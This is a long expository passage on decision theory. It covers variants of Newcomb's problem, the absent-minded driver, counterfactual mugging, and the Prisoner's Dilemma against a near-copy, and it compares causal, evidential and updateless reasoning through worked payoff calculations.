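These results assume that each dollar is worth as much to you as the last. Otherwise x no longer cancels out, and your choice depends on what you think is already in the box. Consider a gambler whose utility is the square of the money she wins and who puts p at 0.001. If she expects the box to be empty, she takes only that box, because she values $1,000 far less than a small chance that the being will fill it. If she expects the box to be full, she takes both, because the extra $1,000 is worth a small risk of losing the million. She therefore wants to do the opposite of whatever the being predicts. Weber shows that the being can be sure of predicting such a person only by threatening never to fill the box, and she has no reason to believe this threat. Otherwise it has to randomise, as the pursuer did at the river.

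A cautious person whose utility is the square root of the money, and who puts p at 0.01, takes only the second box if she expects it to be full and both boxes if she expects it to be empty. Either expectation can come true, since the being predicts her choice correctly in both cases. Weber claims that the full box is the only equilibrium, but it is hard to see why, because the being scores 0 either way and wouldn't gain by switching. She is $999,000 better off if they both expect a full box.

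Weber notes that a device could replace the being in the last step without changing the outcome. With probability p, the device would ensure that the prize was in the box if and only if you took only that box, and otherwise it would do nothing. He still prefers the version with two players, because a game against a machine doesn't explain why the being would want to act this way. That explanation is useful to a theorist. Someone who values each dollar equally can choose correctly without it, but the gambler and the cautious person need it because they have to guess what the being did at the start, which depends on what it expected of them.

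Weber suggests that p can also be read as a measure of the being's inability to commit itself. At p = 0, it cannot change what it first put in the box, and at p = 1, it always can. The chooser does better when the being can't commit, because her act then has some influence on what she gets.

Sometimes the chooser is the one who would like to commit. Weber recounts an example from economics that John Broome published in 1989. A government decides whether to expand the money supply while the public tries to guess what it will do. These are the results, from the government's point of view:

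| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government expands | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |
| Government doesn't expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |

Expanding is better for the government whatever the public expects, just as taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has predicted. The public realises this, so the government ends up with inflation. A government that could bind itself in advance would get the second-best result instead. The public resembles the accuracy-seeker in one respect, because workers and firms lose money when they guess wrongly about prices.

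### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

If the predictor can change the contents after you choose, your choice can make the million disappear, which Nozick's problem rules out. *Newcomb's problem*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes a variant in which the predictor always puts the million in the box, then removes it through a hidden trapdoor if you also take the other box. This is equivalent to Weber's game with p = 1. With p = 0.01, the trapdoor works one time in a hundred. Even causal decision theorists take only one box if the trapdoor is reliable enough. They compare a probability p of affecting the $1,000,000 with a certain $1,000, which gives exactly Weber's threshold.

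Weber calls the chooser's belief the "secret ingredient" that resolves the paradox. This has some merit, because if a stranger with a perfect record put two boxes in front of you, you could reasonably think there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of sleight of hand, which would be enough to justify taking one box. Some people may one-box for this reason.

But the suspicion of a trick doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, because Nozick can stipulate that p = 0. The solution to Weber's game is then to take both boxes, for $1,000. Weber's being works out what you will do from your beliefs and the prizes, whereas Nozick's being has somehow examined you. If you surprised Weber's being by taking one box, you would find it empty, but Nozick's being would probably have predicted your choice and left you the million. So Weber has solved a related problem, and the original remains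 open for anyone who accepts its stipulations.

### Fixed in advance or chosen by an antagonist

Wolpert and Benford (2013) think the paradox arises before anyone's goals come into it. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers assume different probability structures, and that Newcomb's story fits either. In *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?*, a longer version of the argument, they call the two sides Fearful and Realist. Let y be your choice and g the being's prediction. You can break down the probability of any combination of the two in either of these ways:

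Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

Realist: P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations are always true, but Fearful and Realist disagree about who controls which part. Fearful thinks the being fixes P(g | y), its accuracy for each choice, and you control only P(y), so you should take one box if the being is accurate enough. Realist thinks the being fixes P(g) and you control P(y | g). You don't know what the being has predicted, so you have to make P(y | g) the same for both predictions, and you do best by taking both boxes.

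Wolpert and Benford mainly argue that these are two different games and that you can't be playing both. Suppose the being is 90% accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and you decide by tossing a coin that is independent of its prediction. It will then be right only half the time, not 90%. If your choice is statistically independent of its prediction, its prediction is also independent of your choice. This independence conflicts with the being's accuracy unless you are certain to make one particular choice. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, which is why they call the exact figure irrelevant.

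A later paper in *Synthese*, *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, builds on their analysis and makes what its abstract calls a "crucial correction" to their formal proof. According to the abstract, reproduced in ICFO's *New publication in Synthese*, the main conclusion still holds: Newcomb's original problem lacks some causal information, and adding it removes the dilemma.

Wolpert and Benford also ask whether the being's behaviour is fixed in advance, as in a decision problem, or whether the being is an antagonist, for example one that loses exactly what you gain. They answer that this makes no difference to the paradox, because the proof does not depend on anyone's utilities. In Fearful's game, the being has only one strategy, so you can describe the game as a decision problem or as a game against Nature.

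They are right about the proof, but Fearful still has to explain why she expects the being's predictions to match people's choices. A being that wanted to predict accurately and could set P(g | y) freely would make them match. An antagonistic being with the same power would predict two-boxing for everyone and keep its million, so Fearful should take both boxes in that case. Her argument for taking one box therefore works only if the being follows a fixed rule or wants to be right.

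It is also doubtful that Realist represents the view of actual two-boxers. Nozick and Lewis accepted that people's choices are closely correlated with the being's predictions, and denied only that your choice influences what is in the box. These claims are consistent if an earlier state of your brain causes both the prediction and the choice. Wolpert and Benford use only two variables, so that earlier state doesn't appear in their analysis. A causal decision theorist can add it, accept the correlation and still take both boxes.

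They point out that their mathematics would be the same if the being made its "prediction" after your choice. Fearful would then worry that the being could see your choice, and Realist would be confident of hiding it. But they add in a footnote that modeling Fearful's reasoning in ordinary game theory would require a game in which you choose first and the being responds, which they say violates Newcomb's stipulation that the being moves first. The same objection applies to Weber's game whenever p is above 0.

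### Repetition and prediction on both sides

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Christoph Schmidt-Petri argues that Nozick's story doesn't make clear whether the game is played once or repeatedly. One-boxers and two-boxers may disagree partly because they have different versions in mind, and each may be right about their own. He adds that the predictor needn't be supernatural. If the predictor and the chooser are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and both want to maximise their payoffs, they will behave alike, which would explain why the predictions come true.

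Weber finds it strained to treat the predictor as a replica of the chooser, since the two have very different roles in Nozick's problem. But repetition matters even if the predictor only wants to be accurate. Suppose it expects you to do whatever you did last time, and there is always a probability d of another round. If you take both boxes today, you gain $1,000 now and lose $1,000,000 in the next round, if there is one. Taking one box is therefore better when d is above 0.001. This is the same as Weber's threshold because in both cases you give up $1,000 for a small chance of affecting whether you get $1,000,000.

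If you and the being both know that there will be exactly ten rounds, your winnings depend heavily on whether the being is a player. Suppose first that a machine fills the box in round one, and after that whenever you took one box in the previous round. You should take one box nine times and both boxes in the tenth round, for a total of $10,001,000. An accuracy-seeker, however, knows that you will take both boxes in the tenth round, so it leaves the box empty in that round whatever you did before. You therefore lose nothing by taking both in the ninth round, which it also knows, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. You get $1,000 a round, or $10,000 in all. Weber cites a similar result for finite repetitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, published by Roy Sorensen in 1985. The accuracy-seeker doesn't suffer, because it is right in all ten rounds, while the machine is wrong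 once.

In 1975, the political scientist Steven Brams had extended Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. He assumed that both prisoners were predictable, like the chooser in Newcomb's problem, and treated one as a leader and the other as a follower. Suppose the follower predicts the leader's choice with accuracy *a* and then makes the same choice she predicted. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, as before, the leader gets an average of 3*a* by cooperating and *a* + 5(1 − *a*) by defecting. Cooperating is better when *a* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

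But a follower who foresees cooperation gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so she has good reason not to copy the leader. Weber objects that Brams treats the accuracy of the predictions as fixed from outside the game, which is generally inconsistent with the game's equilibrium. The leader could rely on a machine to match the leader's choice 90% of the time if that were its known accuracy, but a follower with her own interests would match the leader's choice only as long as she benefited from doing so.

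## One agent deciding at several points: the absent-minded driver and counterfactual mugging

So far, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has been either a fixed part of the situation or a second player. Its forecast could also be one of your own decisions. Suppose the predictor runs a faithful simulation of you. You then decide twice, once inside the simulation and once in front of the boxes, and you can't tell which decision you are making because both occasions look the same. Newcomb's problem then resembles a puzzle that two economists devised about a driver with a bad memory.

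### Decision points you can't tell apart

Game theorists often draw a decision problem as a tree. It branches wherever you make a choice or chance intervenes, and each path through it ends in a payoff. An information set is a group of decision points that you can't tell apart when you reach one of them. Suppose you have to call a coin that has landed out of sight. The point where it shows heads and the point where it shows tails belong to the same information set. You can assign a probability to each, but your strategy has to give the same instruction for both.

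An agent with perfect recall never forgets what she knew or did. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, studied agents who do forget. They use the term "absentmindedness" for cases where a single path passes through the same information set twice. Some formal theories of games exclude such cases by definition. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) calls this exclusion the "Heraclitus property", presumably after the philosopher who held that nobody steps into the same river twice. The paper still accepts that a story about an absent-minded person need not be contradictory.

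### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver is sitting in a bar, planning his trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he drives past both, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

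A plan to exit gets him 0, because he will leave at the first exit. A plan to continue gets him 1. He can do better by randomising. Let p be the probability that he continues at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he ends up at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the best value of p is 2/3, which gives him 4/3. Tossing a coin at each exit would give him 1.25.

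The driver randomises because he needs to do different things at two places he can't tell apart, not because someone is trying to guess his route, as with the fugitive at the river. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with proving in 1957 that randomising can beat every definite plan in a single-agent problem only if the agent is absent-minded.

### Second thoughts on the road

The problem arises when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders his plan. Suppose first that he can't randomise, so his plan is to continue. Since this plan takes him past both exits, he thinks there is a 50% chance that he is at the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. And if he would exit at any exit he reached, this must be the first, where exiting is worth nothing.

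The same thing happens if he can randomise. Under the plan of continuing with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so out of every five times he reaches an exit, three are at the first. He therefore thinks there is a 60% chance that he is at the first exit. If he can now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is:

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

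This is 1.6 if he keeps to p = 2/3, but 1.8 if he switches to p = 1/3. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, but its expected payoff, evaluated at the bar, is only about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there. He has to take his behaviour at the other exit as given, while knowing that the same reasoning will apply to it. Let q be the probability that he continues at the other exit. A wiki article, Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, works out how much his expected payoff rises as he becomes more likely to continue at this one:

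(4 − 6q)/(1 + q)

If q is below 2/3, he should definitely continue, but doing that at both exits would make q equal to 1. If q is above 2/3, he should definitely exit, but doing that at both exits would make q equal to 0. At q = 2/3, continuing and exiting are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

He also has no reason at that moment to follow it, since always exiting here looks just as good. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a post with the same title on the forum LessWrong, adds that the method fails if he can't randomise. If he expects to continue at the other exit, he wants to exit at this one, and vice versa. Neither choice is stable, even though always continuing is clearly the better of the two plans. The post asks why he shouldn't just carry out the plan he made in the bar, either by remembering it or by working it out again.

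Piccione and Rubinstein replied to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). They were not persuaded that Aumann and his colleagues had found the only correct approach. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would make the driver think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They thought both ways of reasoning had some appeal.

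The driver should follow the plan, because he collects one payoff per trip, however many exits he passes. Take three typical trips under the best plan. One ends at the first exit and pays 0, and the other two reach the second exit and pay an average of 2 each, so the average per trip is 4/3. But if he averages over every exit he reaches, he counts the two better trips twice and gets 1.6. This explains why, as Grove and Halpern noticed, he would accept 4/3 at the bar to call off the trip but refuse the same offer on the road. The average per exit is highest when he continues with probability 0.53, but that lowers his average per trip to 1.28.

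Another economist, Itzhak Gilboa, proposed treating the driver as two separate agents. Each takes the other's behaviour as given, and each is equally likely to act first. If both continue with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing. But this game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. They get home whenever the one who continues goes first, so their average payoff is 2. The driver can't achieve this, because he can't know which agent he is supposed to be. Piccione and Rubinstein also doubted that anyone would think about a drive home in this way.

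### Replacing the predictor with a decision point

The driver's two decisions match because he is the same person with the same information, and no predictor is involved. The LessWrong post *How to formalize predictors* uses this kind of link to get rid of predictors altogether. It asks what a predictor learns about you if you decide by tossing a coin. It might learn:

- the exact probability with which you will take one box;
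- one decision, drawn at random with the same probabilities as yours; or
- what you will actually do, including how the coin lands.

A predictor that knows your exact probabilities may leave you with no best strategy. Suppose it fills the second box unless you are certain to take both. You would want the probability of taking both to be as close to 1 as possible, but at exactly 1 you lose the million. To predict your actual choice, the predictor would also have to foresee the result of every coin or die you might use. The post therefore prefers to treat the prediction as a random draw, or sample. You can represent the sample as another decision point in your own information set, which removes the predictor from the tree.

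In Newcomb's problem, the added point comes first. If you choose one box there, the second box gets the million, and otherwise it stays empty. You then reach the boxes themselves and choose again, without knowing which of the two points you are at. Let q be the probability that you take one box at either point:

| Sampled decision | Decision at the boxes | Probability | You receive |
|---|---|---|---|
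| One box | One box | q² | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both | q(1 − q) | $1,001,000 |
| Both | One box | (1 − q)q | $0 |
| Both | Both | (1 − q)² | $1,000 |

The million is in the box in the first two rows, which together have probability q. You get the $1,000 in the second and fourth rows, which together have probability 1 − q. Your average winnings are therefore:

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

This is highest when q = 1, so you do best by always taking one box. Unlike the driver, you gain nothing by randomising. Taking both boxes 49% of the time is worth only $510,490 here, compared with $1,000,490 against a being that wanted to be right.

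The result changes slightly if the predictor takes three samples and follows the majority. A single two-boxing sample no longer empties the box, so your best policy is to take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which earns 8 cents more on average than always taking one. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) likewise concludes that choosing at random may be best against a predictor that runs several unreliable simulations.

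You can also reach the one-box answer without planning ahead. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a causal decision theorist who thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in the simulation. If she is, taking one box puts a million dollars in the real box. If she isn't, it costs her $1,000. On average, one-boxing is better by $499,500. It would still be better if the chance were one in a thousand, the same threshold as in Weber's game, where the being might reopen the box.

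But her answer can depend on how she forms her beliefs. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin, simulates you on tails and fills the second box at random on heads, so it is right 75% of the time. "Halfers" give tails a probability of 1/2 and split this between the simulation and the real choice, so they put the chance of being simulated at 1/4. "Thirders" count one occasion for choosing under heads and two under tails, which makes the chance 1/3. With the usual prizes, both take one box. If the first box holds $400,000, a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes, because she thinks one-boxing has a 1/4 chance of gaining her a million and a 3/4 chance of losing her $400,000. A thirder still takes one. Calculated in advance, without using the disputed probability, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000.

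### Paying after the coin has landed

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov, a perfectly honest predictor called Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You hadn't heard of this arrangement before the toss, and you will never see Omega again.

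You can use an extra decision point here too. If the coin lands heads, Omega samples your response to the request for $100, and if it lands tails, you face the request itself. Let r be the probability that you pay. In advance, your policy is worth:

0.5 × 10,000r − 0.5 × 100r = 4,950r

So the best policy is to always pay, which is worth $4,950. If you had known about the deal, you could have signed a contract with someone else that would cost you $1,000 if you refused Omega. But you didn't know, and the coin has landed. Nesov writes of paying now that "Nothing good happens if you do that," since you would lose $100 and can no longer get the $10,000.

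Drawing the tree doesn't resolve this objection. In counterfactual mugging, each path passes through the information set only once, because the coin sends you to one point or the other, whereas in the driver's problem and Newcomb's a single path can pass through it twice. You therefore have perfect recall, and Piccione and Rubinstein point out that with perfect recall, the best plan remains the best as you carry it out. So if Omega asks you for $100 and you think there is a 50% chance that you are only its sample, paying is still worth $4,950 on average. But Nesov stipulates that you know the coin landed tails. If you do know that, you can't be the sample, your information set contains a single point, and paying costs you $100.

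According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay. Updateless decision theory recommends paying, because it holds that you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned anything about your situation. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you should pay when asked. Another replied that you have already lost the coin toss, so paying can't improve your chances.

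A third commenter compared the problem to a lottery. The last two tickets cost $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You aren't home when the seller calls, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably feel they owed Bob the money. But Bob spent $100 on your behalf, whereas Omega has spent nothing, and other commenters noted that you will go on dealing with Bob.

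Another reply involves a second being, No-mega, which gives you $10,000 only if you would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Some commenters said you can ignore No-mega once Omega appears, but followers of updateless decision theory can't dismiss it for that reason, because they judge policies by the probabilities they had before Omega appeared. Their case for paying therefore depends on No-mega having been unlikely beforehand.

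The absent-minded driver case gives little support to paying in counterfactual mugging. The driver doesn't know where he is, so following his plan may still get him home. Someone who knows the coin landed tails can follow the best plan only for the sake of an outcome she knows didn't happen.

### When the forecast isn't your decision

The extra decision point is appropriate only if the forecast works like a decision of yours. Neal argues that someone could use present-day technology to build a predictor based on statistical patterns in information such as people's ages and course grades. It would be far from perfect, but accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. A forecast based on your grades isn't a decision you make, and you have no reason to wonder whether you are inside it. Neal therefore recommends taking both boxes.

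He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, and that you should then take one box even under CDT. Scott Aaronson similarly suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that predicting your choice reliably is a "you-complete" problem, meaning that anything able to solve it must contain a copy of you.

Cooper and colleagues consider a bolder view, on which you should identify with any prediction that is certain to match your choice, however the predictor made it. But they note that if the predictor read your DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing even when you plan ahead, provided you make the plan after you are born. Their mathematical results are also limited. A fixed number of samples can represent a predictor exactly only if its behaviour depends on your probabilities through a particular kind of polynomial, such as q² or q³. The researchers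 can approximate any other dependence that has no sudden jumps. Where there is a jump, as with the being that fills the box unless you are certain to take both, they show that in some cases no reasonable beliefs about where you are will make CDT agree with the best plan.

If the predictor simulates you, the simulation may be an agent in its own right, as Neal argued in an earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. On a functionalist view of consciousness, having a mind depends on how something works rather than what it is made of. An accurate simulation of you would then be another conscious being, and you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the real box to be full or empty, so the case, like Weber's game, is no longer quite Newcomb's problem.

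Cooper and colleagues' figure of $499,500 also depends on the simulated person wanting the real person to get the million. She might instead care only about money she will spend herself. If she is the simulation, she will get nothing whatever she chooses. If she is the real person, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. With a 50% chance of each, two-boxing is better by $500 on average. The tree left out this possibility because it gave each path a single payoff shared by both decision points. Copies with separate payoffs are in a game with each other, and one may gain at the other's expense.

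### Coordination without bargaining

Isbell interpreted a player with imperfect recall as an organisation whose members all want the same thing, act at different times and can't tell each other everything, so no individual has to be forgetful. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) applies the same idea to games between teams, treating a team whose members have different information as a single "meta-player" with imperfect recall. A theorist can describe the same situation as one forgetful agent or as several agents with one aim.

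Agents with one aim can still do badly. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives an example in which one person decides at two points, and treats each point as a separate self. Both selves receive the same payoff:

| | Second self goes left | Second self goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First self goes left | 1 | 0 |
| First self goes right | 0 | λ |

λ can be as large as you like. Suppose it is a million. If each self expects the other to go left, each does best by going left, and they get 1 instead of a million. Neither can improve the result alone, although they want exactly the same thing.

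The selves in the table would only need to tell each other the plan. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* observes that the best joint plan for agents with the same payoffs is always a Nash equilibrium. If one of them could gain by departing from it, all of them would, and it wouldn't be the best plan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player who has promised to cooperate gets 5 instead of 3 by breaking her word. The selves gain nothing by breaking theirs, so they don't need contracts or threats, and neither has anything to offer the other in return for going right.

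The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the reasoning behind choices like paying Omega as something like "cooperating with your past self". This fits the driver quite well, since he made a plan in the bar and still has the same aim on the road, which is to get home. Aumann and his colleagues also thought he could coordinate his decisions only before setting out. But because his aim hasn't changed, he doesn't need to bargain with his earlier self. The person facing Omega never made a plan, and if she now cares only about the world in which the coin landed tails, she no longer wants the same thing as her earlier self, who would have welcomed the deal.

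## The Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy

Suppose someone makes a copy of you and has the two of you play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, in separate rooms. The copy is a player in the game, since she has options, wants money for herself, and knows what you are likely to be thinking. She also reasons almost exactly as you do, so you have good reason to expect her to make the same choice. Nozick described a similar dilemma between twins in his 1969 paper. The puzzle is whether her similarity to you gives you a reason to cooperate, and whether it matters that she is a person rather than a prediction of your choice.

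### Lewis's argument, clause by clause

Lewis retold the Prisoner's Dilemma using the prizes from Newcomb's problem. You and another prisoner each have a transparent box in front of you with $1,000 in it. You may take the $1,000 or leave it. Leaving it earns you nothing, but it gets the other prisoner $1,000,000, and her choice affects you in the same way. These are your winnings:

| | She leaves her thousand | She takes her thousand |
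|---|---|---|
| You leave yours | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take yours | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Lewis breaks your decision down into three clauses:

1. You are offered a thousand dollars, which you can take or leave.
2. You may also get a million, but nothing you do now has any effect on whether you get it.
3. You get the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves her thousand.

The first two clauses apply unchanged to Newcomb's problem. Only the third differs, because the player gets the million if and only if the predictor predicts that she will leave the thousand. Lewis turns this clause into the prisoner's version by removing details he thinks are inessential.

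He first argues that the prediction could happen before, during or even after your choice, as long as you can't influence it, though the story is more dramatic if the million is already in the box. As his computerised version showed, nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided the million depends on some process whose result would justify predicting that you will leave the thousand.

Simulation is one such process. You could build a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of her situation, and see whether it takes the thousand. Lewis lets almost anything serve as a replica, including a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. The replica doesn't have to be a good one, because with these prizes EDT and CDT disagree once average accuracy exceeds 0.5005. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner. "My replica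 leaves its thousand" then becomes "the other prisoner leaves hers", which is the third clause.

Each prisoner is therefore the chooser in one Newcomb's problem and a rough simulation of the chooser in another, a role that an equally reliable abacus could fill. Lewis concluded that anyone who takes one box because one-boxers usually find the million should, for the same reason, cooperate with a partner who thinks as she does. He himself favored taking both boxes and defecting, however alike the prisoners were. He pointed out that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", in reply to people who thought Newcomb's problem too outlandish to teach us anything.

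### Players who match for separate reasons

Sobel argued in 1985 that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb's problems, even among those where the players are nearly certain to choose alike. Suppose you are 99% sure that you will take the thousand, because you know you are greedy. You are also 99% sure that the other prisoner will take hers, because you have heard that she is in debt. If the two choices are independent, the chance that you both do the same thing is 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%, but your choice is no evidence about hers. Whatever you do, there is a 1% chance that she leaves her thousand and you get $1 million, so leaving yours is worth $10,000 on average and taking it is worth $11,000. Taking it is the rational choice under both EDT and CDT.

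Badici replied that Sobel had the wrong kind of likeness in mind, because Lewis's replicas reason alike, whereas Sobel's players only end up acting alike. Lewis had also allowed for cases where the theories don't conflict. He wrote in a footnote that if the prisoners are too different, or both tend to choose at random, everyone agrees that they should take the thousand, but that we could still call this a version of Newcomb's problem.

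The footnote seems too broad. If both prisoners toss coins, the other prisoner's result wouldn't justify any prediction about yours, so it doesn't seem to meet Lewis's own condition. A safer claim is that a Prisoner's Dilemma contains a Newcomb's problem whenever each prisoner's choice is evidence about the other's. That includes the near-copy but excludes Sobel's debtor.

### Whether a close copy removes the dilemma

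Bermúdez argued in 2013 that the prisoners may be too similar to face a real Prisoner's Dilemma. In his view, a Prisoner's Dilemma can be a Newcomb's problem only if each player is highly confident that the other is a reliable replica. But then neither player can take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently. A real Prisoner's Dilemma requires the players to consider all four outcomes, so he thought that making it resemble Newcomb's problem meant it was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

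Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, rejected this argument and sided with Lewis. Badici later replied that Lewis never required high confidence, only some process that could be used to predict your choice. The other prisoner's decision can be such a process even if it predicts poorly. If she matches you 60% of the time, all four outcomes are possible, and with Lewis's prizes EDT and CDT still disagree.

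Bermúdez's objection is also weak when the copy is nearly perfect. An excellent predictor makes two of the four outcomes in Newcomb's problem just as unlikely, and philosophers still argue about the $1,001,000 that a two-boxer would get if the predictor were wrong. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains why causal decision theorists keep such outcomes in the payoff table. Even if you are certain that you and your copy will choose alike, nothing you can do would stop her from cooperating while you defect, and for a causal decision theorist that is enough to make the outcome relevant.

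### Woodward on repeated dilemmas

In *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, Woodward (2006) objected to Lewis's remark about real life. Countries deciding on trade barriers and companies setting prices against a single competitor do face Prisoner's Dilemmas, but repeatedly and often with the same partner, so always defecting is usually a poor plan. Woodward also denied that repeating Newcomb's problem would be similar, because two partners can benefit each other and it is unclear what would benefit the predictor. The most he could infer about its preferences was that it wants you to get something but not everything, and doesn't care whether you get $1,000 or $1,000,000.

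Woodward is right about trade and prices, but Lewis's second clause already excludes these cases. If leaving your thousand today makes your partner more likely to leave hers next week, your choice affects whether you get a million. Repetition makes no difference to a causal decision theorist unless the other player can respond to what you did. Over a hundred rounds against someone who never learned your choices, you would earn $100,000 more by always taking the thousand than by always leaving it, whatever she did. So Woodward gives us reason to think that pure examples of Lewis's problem are rarer than Lewis suggested, but not that the two problems differ when played once.

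### How likely the copy has to be to match you

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and your near-copy chooses as you do with probability m, whichever choice you make. EDT then values cooperating at 3m and defecting at 5 − 4m, so you should cooperate if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Defecting is worth 2.6 and cooperating 1.8 if m is 60%, while cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8 if m is 80%. This correlation argument for cooperating uses the same calculation as Brams's game between a leader and a follower, although the follower deliberately matched the leader's choice and neither you nor your copy is imitating the other.

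The threshold depends on the payoffs. With 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is 75%, compared with just over 50% for Lewis's prizes.

What the other player does when you defect also matters. Let c be the probability that she cooperates if you cooperate, and d the probability that she cooperates if you defect. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3c is greater than 1 + 4d. If she is 98% likely to cooperate when you do and 50% likely when you don't, cooperating is worth 2.94 and defecting is worth 3, so EDT recommends defecting. A partner who often cooperates even when you defect gives you less reason to cooperate, because your defecting is weaker evidence that she will defect.

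CDT recommends defecting at every value of m, including 100%. As before, defecting is better by 1 + q, where q is your probability that the other player cooperates. Oddly, if you can predict your own choice, then the more confident you are that you will both cooperate, the more you would gain by defecting. Suppose you notice that you are inclined to cooperate, and infer that your copy probably is too. If this raises q from 0.1 to 0.9, the advantage of defecting grows from 1.1 to 1.9. Some philosophers would reject this example because they deny that you can assign probabilities to your own act while you are still deciding.

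Two copies who follow CDT get 1 each, and two who follow EDT get 3 each. Causal decision theorists don't think this shows that the CDT copies chose badly. They point out, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that each copy would have got nothing by cooperating, because its partner was going to defect.

### Whether you can reasonably expect a match

Bonanno examines a player who believes that the other player will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. He calls a choice rational if it is the best one given the chooser's preferences and beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken. By this definition, someone who believes the world is about to end can rationally sell their house and spend the money on warning people. The player can also rationally cooperate, so anyone who disagrees has to criticise her belief.

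Critics usually say she has forgotten that the choices are causally independent. The philosophers William Harper and Robert Stalnaker treat this independence as part of what it means for players to choose simultaneously. Switching from cooperating to defecting can't make the other player switch too. So when she considers defecting, she should keep her existing belief about the other player's choice. Bonanno points out that standard definitions of rational play usually build in this requirement without stating it.

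But he doubts that rationality requires it, and uses an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann to explain why. Suppose you are playing a game with two people who went to the same business school. You don't know what the school taught, but you think they will probably do the same thing. You can believe this without thinking that either influences the other, and game theorists don't consider the belief irrational. Bonanno concludes that a player who expects someone else's choice to match her own may hold a far-fetched belief, but not necessarily an irrational one.

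It isn't far-fetched to believe that a near-copy will choose as you do. But a causal decision theorist can believe this and still defect, just as she can accept that Newcomb's predictor is accurate and take both boxes. Bonanno's example shows that you can reasonably expect a match, but not that you should choose an action because it would be good news about someone else's choice.

### Superrational players

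In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argued that rational players should expect to make the same choice even if they are strangers. If reason settles what to do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the answer must be the same for everyone, just as two children who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. Rational players will therefore all cooperate or all defect. Each player does better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects, so Hofstadter concluded that the rational choice is to cooperate.

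Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason like this, count on the others to do the same, count on the others to count on it, and so on. He thinks they should cooperate even if the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. If you find a mistake in your division and change your answer from 49 to 39, you will expect the other envelopes to contain 39 too, but you won't think you changed their contents.

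He also considered players who choose at random. If both cooperate with probability p, each gets an average of 1 + 3p − p². This is highest when p = 1, so they do best by always cooperating. Randomising does help in his "Platonia Dilemma", in which a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends her a telegram, but pays nobody if two or more reply. If all twenty make the same choice, nobody wins. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number came up, which gives each slightly less than a 2% chance of winning.

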